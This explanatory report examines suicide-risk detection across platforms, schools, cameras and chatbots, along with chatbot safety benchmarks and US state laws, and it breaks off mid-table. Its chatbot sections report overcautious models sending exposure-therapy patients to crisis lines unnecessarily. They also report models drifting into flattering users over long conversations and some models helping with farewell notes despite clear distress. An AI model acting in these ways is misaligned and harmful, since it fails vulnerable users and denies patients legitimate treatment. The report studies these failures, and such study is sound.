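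That pattern is well documented but is weak evidence that hospitals cause the increase. Hospitals admit people who are already at high risk, so their patients would have a higher suicide rate even if treatment helped. The more certain harm is that a frightening experience may discourage someone from asking for help again.

Doctors may find it hard to ignore a high-risk prediction even when they suspect it is a false alarm. If they send the patient home and the patient then attempts suicide, the prediction could become evidence in a malpractice suit. Doctors might also withhold useful medication, such as opioids after surgery, for fear of an overdose. These risks mainly arise when a prediction reaches a medical record. An ordinary flag on a social media post would not end up there unless it led to a hospital visit.

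The risk of stigma outside medicine is more speculative. Marks feared that life insurers, employers and landlords could buy suicide predictions and use them to turn people away, but he gave no case of this happening. His closest example was a complaint by the US housing department that Facebook let advertisers exclude people with disabilities from housing ads, which did not involve suicide predictions. Facebook said it never used those predictions for advertising. The harm Marks feared is still legally possible, because HIPAA does not cover most platforms.

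Marks said in the MPR News report that people might also hide their distress to avoid a visit from the police, though without evidence that this had happened on Facebook. Reluctant users of Koko did worry that calling a crisis hotline would bring the police, and the same fear probably affects what some people post. In 2014, after complaints about privacy, the British charity Samaritans withdrew Samaritans Radar, which alerted Twitter users to worrying tweets by people they followed.

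If people do stop posting about suicidal thoughts, detection becomes less accurate for those who most want to avoid it. They may also lose the support of friends who would have replied to an honest post. A company would have trouble noticing this, since fewer suicidal posts could mean either that users are safer or that they have stopped disclosing these thoughts.

Missed cases pose a similar problem, because people the software overlooks may never appear in the company's statistics. They are no worse off than they would be without the software, unless others relied on it. Marks cites researchers who warned that risk scores could give clinicians "false reassurance," and friends might likewise assume that a platform is monitoring for suicide risk.

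When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, no other human may find out. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a 29-year-old woman who later died had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother had noticed her anxiety but attributed it to her job search.

### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

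Chatbot companies have since begun alerting families and friends, which avoids some of the dangers of calling the police. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. It might refer users who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

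A month later, the company started alerting parents who had linked their accounts to their teenagers'. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a small team reviews possible signs of self-harm and contacts the parents if it sees acute distress, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false but considered this better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

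By April 2026 OpenAI had a firmer policy on violence than on suicide. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI commits to notifying law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. When users are at risk of suicide, it relies on crisis resources, alerts to parents and, since May, trusted contacts whom adults can choose. Meta is going further by building emergency calls for Meta AI that would also cover adults who have named no contact.

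OpenAI's trusted contacts have an advantage over parents and police because the user chose them. A teenager may be distressed because of a parent, and an alert to that parent could make life at home worse. But the feature helps only users who named someone while they were well enough to do so, and only if that person accepted the invitation within a week. Someone who hides their suicidal thoughts from everyone they know is unlikely to set it up.

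Meta has two kinds of alert for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, one of which responds to a teenager's searches. Instagram already blocked searches for suicide and self-harm content, and now it also tells parents if a teenager tries several within a short time. Meta introduced these alerts in four countries early in 2026 and had extended them worldwide by August, according to its *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Meta set the threshold low enough that it would alert some parents unnecessarily, but recognized that too many alerts would make them less useful.

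The other kind of alert covers conversations with Meta AI. A separate AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person checks each flagged chat before Meta alerts the parents. If the teenager's intention is unclear, Meta sends the alert, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). This makes sense if parents respond calmly, and Meta gives them expert advice on how to talk with their teenager about it. Meta has not described a similar human check for the search alerts, which could reach the parents of a student researching an essay.

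An independent test suggests that ChatGPT's alerts have the opposite fault. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers in the summer of 2026, and its 450 prompts produced two alerts to parents (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. Chakarian reported the results alongside OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of its products (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026).

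Calculating the share of emergencies detected would require counting only the conversations that showed acute distress on accounts linked to a parent. The result of two out of 450 (0.4%) does not measure this, because a good system should not send an alert for every prompt about a difficult subject, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that some of its test accounts were not linked. Still, it is hard to see why parents would rely on alerts that appeared so rarely in a test of the product's safety for teenagers.

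A teenager without a linked parent still gets the teen version of ChatGPT, but the linking requirement means that nobody receives an alert. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. The parents who do set them up may already be the most attentive.

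Alerts can also arrive too late. When OpenAI's alerts to parents began, people expected them to arrive hours after a worrying conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. OpenAI's one-hour target for alerting trusted contacts is a large improvement but may still be too slow in an emergency.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta needed a regulator's approval to launch these features, and neither gave evidence of an effect on suicide when it announced its alerts. To measure an effect, they would have to follow users after an alert and compare them with similar users whose families received no alert.

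### Monitoring students

Many US school districts also buy software, such as Gaggle or GoGuardian, that searches what students write or look up on school accounts and devices. If the software finds a possible reference to suicide, it can alert school staff, and some services have their own employees check the alert first. Students open an app like Alongside or Sonar because they want support, but monitoring software can search their homework and private notes even if they haven't asked for help.

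A school district approves the software by signing a contract. It does not need the FDA's permission to use a tool that only alerts staff to worrying text, and it would not ordinarily classify the monitoring as research. A student who needs a school laptop for homework may have no practical way to refuse the monitoring.

Schools have one advantage over Facebook, because a counselor who receives an alert may know the student and can ask them that day what they meant. If an English essay about *Romeo and Juliet* triggers an alert, it should lead to nothing worse than a short conversation. This advantage disappears if the alert arrives at night and the school passes it to the police.

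The effect of this monitoring on student suicides remains unknown. Districts can count alerts, and staff may remember students they believe an alert saved, but neither shows what would have happened without the monitoring. A useful study would compare similar schools with and without the software and record false alarms, punishments and students who stopped confiding in anyone.

### Cameras in public places

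About a third of suicides in the UK happen in public places, and the organizations that run those places increasingly use software to watch for people at risk. The simplest systems detect when someone enters a restricted area. Others analyze video for behavior such as lingering or pacing. The people being watched have not opened an account or accepted terms of service.

Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues (2026), in *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, surveyed 108 UK professionals and identified 72 smart surveillance systems. About two-thirds were at high-risk locations. The most common technologies were motion-activated cameras, cameras with AI analysis, and cameras that read license plates. Of the 72 systems, 58% alerted a control room and 80% led to a response by a person.

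Participants thought the technology could guide rescuers but doubted that it could prevent suicides on its own. A control room may detect someone immediately but have nobody close enough to reach them. Many of the systems were designed for other purposes, such as preventing crime, and participants raised legal and ethical concerns about using them to prevent suicide. The survey describes well how people use the technology, but its 72 examples came from people who chose to respond, so they can't be used to estimate how common that use is across the country.

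Public health guidance in England recommends smart surveillance as one way to help people intervene at high-risk locations, but warns that it is not a solution by itself. The guidance does not certify that any particular system works, and whoever runs the site generally decides whether to install one.

Researchers have measured the effect of cameras on suicide more directly than that of platforms or chatbots, and the results are mostly disappointing. *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces* (Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from eight countries. Only one provided clear evidence of fewer suicides, a 63% decrease at a bridge with a smart surveillance system. That system's sensor wires also made access harder, and physical barriers are already known to work, so the detection software may have contributed little to the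 decrease.

Ordinary security cameras had mixed results. One study associated them with a 7% lower suicide rate at railway stations, while two studies of metro stations found no significant effect. At an Australian site, camera operators found the person police asked them to look for in 40% of requests in 2012, up from 9% in 2010. An early study there found no significant change in deaths. The site also gained new fencing and crisis telephones, so researchers could not isolate the effect of the cameras.

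In two other studies, rescues and other interventions rose by 140% and 520% after smart systems were installed on bridges, but suicide rates did not change. The systems may have led rescuers to many people who would not have died. Deaths at a single location may also be too few for a study to detect a real improvement. The results do not separate these explanations, but they suggest that the number of interventions is not a reliable measure of lives saved, whether the count comes from a bridge or from Meta's emergency referrals.

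The most ambitious systems have even less evidence to support them. Joyner and colleagues found no study of whether suicides in public places fall when technology is used to detect emotions, identify particular people or forecast a suicide attempt. UK police may put people who pose a risk to themselves on watchlists for live facial recognition, but it is unclear whether any force has done this to prevent suicide. Someone listed by mistake could be flagged at every station and shopping street where the police use the cameras, long after a wellness check would have ended.

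## What happens when people in crisis turn to chatbots?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released the estimate in October 2025, so that share was over a million people a week, as Çelebi (2025) noted in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

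The true number could be quite a bit higher or lower. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations and used software to look for them in real traffic. It acknowledged that the software raises some false alarms but gave no error rate with the estimate. As with Facebook's system, even a small error rate matters a lot. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who showed no such signs, those users would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out people who only hinted at their intentions. The weekly figure also doesn't show how many different people would be counted over a year, because some return every week. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

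The estimate came with an update to GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time and has since been replaced. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated grader rated the updated model 91% compliant with the company's standards, up from 77% before the update. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of a million people got a bad answer. OpenAI also wrote the standards itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

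### How good are the answers?

Chatbots did poorly in early independent tests. In a study published in August 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent suicidal messages to 24 mental-health chatbots and five general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. None of the 29 gave an adequate response. Scienceline reported that the researchers rated 15 as marginal, meaning that the help fell short but probably didn't increase the danger, and 14 as inadequate. Some chatbots gave crisis numbers for the wrong country. The researchers called for minimum safety standards and independent audits, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

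That same month, Ryan McBain of RAND and his colleagues found that chatbots could avoid direct answers to the most dangerous suicide-related questions but were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, describes the same pattern across several families of models. Companies have since replaced most of the models from 2025.

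In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions that OpenAI had launched the month before. They wrote 60 medical scenarios, varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, and compared the tool's advice with that of three physicians. The tool was supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line, but its alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described how they intended to hurt themselves, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The researchers tested the tool at only one point in time, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem since.

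Newer models have done better in tests. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but then supplied the material anyway, and these would pass a test that only checked for a crisis number.

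*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, fall 2026) tested 33 models on 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients were suicidal, and others faced domestic violence, substance misuse or no particular risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and the lowest among the 125 combinations of model and settings was 81. The models did worst at exploring risk, which means asking questions that reveal how much danger a person is in. They averaged 79.9 on this, and the lowest score was 22.1. Making the models reason for longer did not help on average.

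Clinicians also find risk hard to judge. When six of them rated conversations for Vowels and colleagues, any two agreed on the severity of the suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. An AI grader, GPT-4o, then scored all the models by the standard these clinicians had agreed on. The simulated patients are a bigger concern, because the researchers checked their realism against 50 real conversations from studies that had excluded people at risk. Real users in crisis may express themselves quite differently. Two of the lead authors worked for a company, Kivira Health, and one has since moved to OpenAI, whose model came first overall.

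Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), at the AI data company Scale AI, set a more demanding standard in *DistressBench*. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed about ten criteria for a good final reply to each. Of the 25 models tested, the best met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Models rarely said anything harmful or preachy. They were much worse at calming a situation, where the median model met 46% of the criteria and the best one nearly 75%.

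Even when a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' steps for connecting the user with help in 35.3% of conversations. But of the 200 such conversations the researchers examined, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. They usually lacked something more specific to the person's situation. More worryingly, the models did about equally well, within one or two percentage points, whether the user was acting on suicidal thoughts or only contemplating them.

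One model's safety filter blocked its answers entirely in 7.5% of conversations. About a third of users whose distress was escalating got no reply, but the filter blocked under 1% of the conversations about suicide planning. Older safety tests mainly count refusals, so they would have scored each blocked answer as a success.

In a follow-up experiment, Rein and colleagues gave models a better reply to compare with their own. Given a criterion, the models could usually identify which reply met it, but without one they generally chose the worse reply. This suggests that the problem is often the standard the models learned rather than a lack of ability. It also means that a regulator could demand better behavior without waiting for new technology, since at least one model on the market already does most of what the clinicians asked for. The exact scores call for caution, because longer replies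 tend to meet more criteria, and adjusting for length would move the top model to seventh place. The scores also matched clinicians' overall impressions only weakly.

### When a hotline number is the wrong answer

Some clinicians worry that models have become too cautious. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and remain with the distress until it becomes more bearable. A therapist who interrupts to reassure them can undermine the treatment.

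The models acknowledged the patient's distress almost every time, but three of the four often interrupted the exercise by telling patients to notice the room around them or take a slow breath. Graders flagged 274 cases in which a model suggested a crisis line or emergency services to someone who was only doing the exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a present emergency, and told a patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from authorities at the scene.

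These examples are convincing, but the broader claims are weakly supported. The most dramatic result, a collapse in quality when patients were at imminent risk, comes from six scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.72 for therapeutic appropriateness in one table and 0.33 in another, under what appear to be the same conditions. All the graders were AI models, and they disagreed widely about what was appropriate. The researchers also did not compare any model with a version that had no safety training, so they could not show that the training caused the problem.

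A second experiment shows how much a chatbot's rating depends on the definition of a good answer. Suhas and colleagues took ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy exercises on subjects such as housework and sleep, and added a statement that the patient had been having thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet completed the exercise and then asked about the patient's safety, which the graders marked as interference. A crisis counselor would probably consider the question good practice, and the clinicians who wrote the criteria for Rein's team might have penalized a reply that left it out.

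Both views can be right, because the best reply depends on whether a clinician is already responsible for the patient. A therapist who has assessed someone can safely let them stay distressed for an hour. ChatGPT usually has no information about whether its user has a therapist, so offering a crisis number is a sensible default. The same default could make a model a poor basis for a treatment that a company wants the FDA to authorize, unless the company changes the model's behavior.

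### Long conversations and dependence

Months of use give a chatbot many more chances to fail than a three-message test does. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It said it was also researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. Two months later it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, which it had chosen and graded itself.

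Outside evidence suggests a problem remains but doesn't measure it well. Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice on risky conversations, had psychologists hold longer conversations with six models. The models handled explicit statements of risk fairly well but missed subtle ones, and their answers got worse as conversations went on, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). In the tests by Rein's team, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations of mostly three messages, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder. The team's testers also tried to provoke failures from one model over about 40 exchanges and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Most often, the model ended up telling the user what they wanted to hear.

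The therapy company Grow Therapy found one cause of this in its own product. Its AI coach drew on earlier conversations and had started to agree too readily with clients about the people in their lives. Each complaint about a friend, for example, became part of the coach's record of the friendship. Clinicians noticed the pattern, and engineers reduced how much of the history the model received, which improved the coach's scores for resisting flattery. But a shorter history is only a partial solution, because it may also leave out that someone was suicidal last week.

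People in crisis sometimes insist that they are fine. Giving a chatbot a longer memory doesn't solve this problem, because it still has to assess whether the claim is true. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses simulations of 60 sessions each to test whether a model accepts an unsupported claim of recovery.

Dependence makes these failures more serious. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that some users showed more than one type of risk. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and family has fewer people who might notice that a conversation has gone wrong. Heavy chatbot use could make people lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason to use a chatbot heavily, so it is hard to say which comes first.

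### Evidence that chatbots can help

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. In 2025, a Dartmouth team published a randomized trial of its chatbot Therabot with 210 adults across the United States. Symptoms of depression and anxiety, and concerns related to eating disorders, fell significantly more among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list. Suhas and colleagues call it the most rigorous trial to date. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no help, and the FDA's advisers wanted a stronger comparison. The trial was also far too small to show an effect on suicide.

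Older chatbots had modest benefits. A 2024 analysis of 18 randomized trials with 3,477 participants found that depression improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation and anxiety by a little less. The benefit peaked at around eight weeks, and researchers found no substantial effect three months later. Trials have since become rarer relative to the number of new products. About half of the studies of rule-based chatbots tested whether the chatbots worked clinically, compared with 16% of studies of those built on large language models.

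*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment, in which Grow Therapy's clients held 352,649 conversations with its AI coach between therapy sessions over about ten months. Clients were using more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and they expressed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. These figures are weak evidence of benefit because an AI model did the scoring, there was no comparison group, and people often feel a little better after writing about a problem anywhere. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

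The report is more useful for its account of how the coach is supervised. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which bar it from diagnosing, guiding trauma work or handling a crisis. A second AI model checks every message for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's own therapist, who decides when the client can use the coach again. Clinicians also review some conversations afterwards, focusing on those that software has rated poorly. They found, for instance, that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted it.

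Scult and colleagues argue that this works better than having a clinician approve every message, because people are bad at watching for rare events and lose concentration within about half an hour. Their argument is plausible, but they don't report how many suicidal clients the system missed or what happened to the clients it flagged.

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* that clinicians failed to reach most of the people their system flagged as at risk. They studied Sona, a wellness chatbot with clinicians on call. In April 2026, 624 adults answered a standard depression questionnaire in the app, and 81 of them (13%) reported recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Clinicians first tried to contact them after 11 minutes on average, but reached only 25. In July, the researchers recruited 650 people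 who already had at least mild symptoms, added text messages, and used software to search the conversations for signs of risk. Clinicians reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered an alert (42%).

These participants had volunteered for a study, supplied their contact details and read that someone might call. A company that telephoned ordinary users without warning would probably reach fewer. The study also suggests that asking directly is worthwhile, because only 50 of the 284 alerts in the second phase came from conversations and the rest from the questionnaire. In the tests by Vowels and colleagues, the models did worst at asking about risk.

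An outside institutional review board exempted the Sona study from full review as a benign behavioral intervention. Koko might have qualified for the same exemption, but Sona's makers, unlike Koko's, asked a board first and obtained participants' consent.

| Product | Who or what looks for danger | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot, during its trial | The research team | Staff contact the participant |
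| Grow Therapy's coach | A second AI model | The conversation stops and the client's therapist gets an alert |
| Sona, during its study | A questionnaire and an AI model | A clinician calls or texts |
| ChatGPT, for adults | Software, then company reviewers | The user sees crisis resources, and a trusted contact may get a notice |
| Headspace's Ebb | Software | The user sees crisis resources |

The clinicians behind the first three products can assess a person and make a plan with them, which neither a crisis number nor a worried friend can do. The evidence of benefit therefore supports chatbots backed by clinicians. It doesn't show that a consumer chatbot without them would help as much, though for someone with no access to a therapist, the realistic alternative may be no support at all.

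### Why a death after chatbot use does not establish cause

More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. At the global average rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The real number could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. But with so many users, many deaths will follow conversations with a chatbot, regardless of what the chatbot said.

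By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. Nobody can rule out serious harm, because an effect of that size would be hidden in national statistics, which change by more than that for other reasons.

Comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether chatbots cause harm, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already getting worse. Similarly, the high suicide rate among hospital patients doesn't show that hospitals cause suicide. Simulations avoid this problem, but they don't measure harm to people. In one that Suhas and colleagues cite, 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots left the simulated user in a worse psychological state. The simulated users were also AI models, so the result reflects a change in how a model answered a questionnaire.

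Individual cases can be more informative. A transcript in which a chatbot encouraged someone to die, or discouraged them from telling their family, is much stronger evidence of harm than the fact that they used one. But it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The 29-year-old woman who confided only in ChatGPT might otherwise have told her mother, or she might have told nobody. Courts hearing lawsuits over such deaths have to decide under their own rules of proof, without waiting for scientific certainty.

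A company could learn more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and comparing the two groups' outcomes. Companies already introduce features this way, and Grow Therapy does it with new versions of its coach. Measuring deaths would be much harder, since they are rare and the company would have to match its accounts with death records.

### What only the companies know

Researchers rely on simulated users largely because they can't see real users' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce make its simulations more realistic by searching their users' chats and sending it anonymized patterns, but they did not share the conversations. For the DelusionEval test, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm. These transcripts show how a conversation can go wrong, but not how often, because people whose conversations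 went well had no reason to come forward.

The companies hold the data that would help, including how many conversations their software flags, which version of a model replied, and whether the user kept talking or opened the link to a crisis line. They can also check a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the software misses. But they often don't know what happened to the user, since someone who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

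US law does little to make chatbot companies share this information. If Therabot's makers sold it as a treatment for depression, they would have to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries it may have contributed to, as makers of medical devices must. A company whose chatbot isn't a device has no such duty, even if its own staff have read the conversation that preceded a death. In its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission requested information once but did not impose a continuing duty to report.

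California's companion-chatbot law goes a little further by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report deaths, harmful replies or cases their software overlooked. A company whose software became worse at recognizing suicidal users would report fewer referrals and could appear to have fewer users in crisis.

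## Do the new US state laws close the gap?

California's reporting duty is part of a wave of state legislation that began in 2025. By late October 2026, sixteen states had eighteen laws on AI therapy or companion chatbots, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey from the maker of a wellness app. Some of these laws restrict who may offer therapy or claim to offer it, which in effect extends professional licensing to software. The others let companies offer companion chatbots but require them to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol. An app can fall under both kinds of law or neither, because the therapy laws mostly depend on what a company offers and the companion laws on what its chatbot can do.

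### The laws, and why published counts differ

Moen counts six states with AI therapy laws: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), published two weeks later, lists seven, adding Colorado and Maine and leaving out Utah.

The lists differ partly because not every law on AI therapy is a ban. Utah regulates mental-health chatbots but allows them, so its law is not a ban. Tennessee's is doubtful as a ban, because its one sentence only stops companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The absence of Colorado and Maine from Moen's list is harder to explain, but it could be because Moen left out laws that were not available from an official source or because Moen counted companion laws separately. Neither list includes California's AB 489, a 2025 law against AI systems that imply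 they hold a health care license, because it covers health care in general.

On Moen's reading, only four states prohibit a company from selling an AI therapist with no licensed professional involved: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois' law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Penalty or damages | Who can bring a case | In force |
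|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Anyone offering therapy to the public, and licensed therapists | A licensed professional must conduct therapy; therapists may use AI only for support tasks | Up to $10,000 per violation | State licensing department | August 1, 2025 |
| Nevada, AB 406 | AI providers, schools and clinicians | No AI system may pose as a therapist or doctor, or be built to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation | State health division | July 1, 2025 |
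| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Tell users it is an AI; do not sell what they type or use it to target ads | Up to $2,500 per violation | State consumer protection division | May 7, 2025 |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Anyone advertising an AI system | Do not present it as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | The state and injured individuals | July 1, 2026 |
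| New York, S-3008C | Operators of AI companions | Crisis protocol; tell users it is an AI | Up to $15,000 a day | State attorney general | November 5, 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocol; tell users it is an AI if they could be misled; extra duties for minors | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | Injured individuals | January 1, 2026 |

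### Illinois: therapy needs a licensed human

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, a company that never called its product therapy could still break the law if the product delivers therapy.

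The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health." On its own, "improve" could cover a meditation app. But the Act exempts publicly available self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company's claims still matter. The exemption clearly applies to a workbook about anxiety, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a chatbot that writes a new reply to each user, and the Act gives no test for deciding.

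Two other exemptions cover religious counseling and peer support. Koko's volunteers, who give each other advice, would probably qualify as peer supporters if they have lived experience of mental illness. The peer-support exemption might not cover replies drafted by GPT-3, because it describes services from individuals.

The Act also limits what licensed therapists can do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar tasks, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, produce treatment plans without their approval, or "detect emotions or mental states." Before a therapist records or transcribes sessions for an AI tool, the client must receive a written explanation and consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, so the kind of consent Koko relied on in its 2022 crisis test would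 not be enough.

The Act also bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. A licensed therapist in Illinois probably could not use Grow Therapy's coach, which alerts the therapist when a client seems to be in danger, but a chatbot with no clinician behind it would be lawful if it counted as self-help. The strictest limits therefore apply to products with human backup, which have the better evidence of benefit. These limits may not apply to psychiatrists, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

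Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher on the Therabot team, pointed out that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to show that an app is safe and effective. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for genuine clinical research, on the grounds that research with safeguards could advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. It can investigate a suspected violation, hold a hearing and impose a penalty based on the harm done, so it can fine a company whose software has no license to revoke. But the Act gives injured users no right to sue and sets no rule for how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user. It also imposes no duties on a company whose product isn't therapy.

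### California: what the chatbot can do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like traits and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it meets this definition. A company therefore can't avoid the law by calling its companion chatbot a study aid.

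Three exemptions narrow the definition:

- A bot is exempt if its operator uses it only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical help.
- A video game character is exempt if it can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- A stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, is exempt if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

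California's definition is slightly broader than New York's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because New York's also refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history and start conversations unprompted. Before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned businesses that the bill could apply to website chatbots and virtual assistants.

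The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it online. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The operator has further duties only to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

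SB 243 is most specific about crisis referrals, which current chatbots already make fairly reliably. It doesn't require chatbots to calm users down or ask about their risk, which the models that Rein's and Vowels' teams tested did much less well. It also sets no standard for the quality of the rest of the conversation, so an operator could show a hotline number and then let the chatbot respond badly, unless a court decided that the operator's protocol was too weak to count as a protocol.

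SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but it does not define these methods or require anyone to approve them. A company could choose a clinical questionnaire, or software it had tested only against its own staff's judgments.

SB 243 leaves most enforcement to individuals. Someone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't create a fine or assign an agency to check protocols, although the state Office of Suicide Prevention will receive the annual reports. Because operators have to publish their protocols, it would be easy to prove that one was missing, but much harder to prove that its absence injured someone.

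California strengthened its rules for children in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbot operators, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The audits address an important weakness of SB 243, because an outsider will examine the product before anyone has to sue, but there is no equivalent for adults in crisis.

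### Four products under the two laws

The table applies the most likely reading of each law to four hypothetical companies that offer their products in both Illinois and California. Courts may read some provisions differently.

| Product | Illinois' therapy act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
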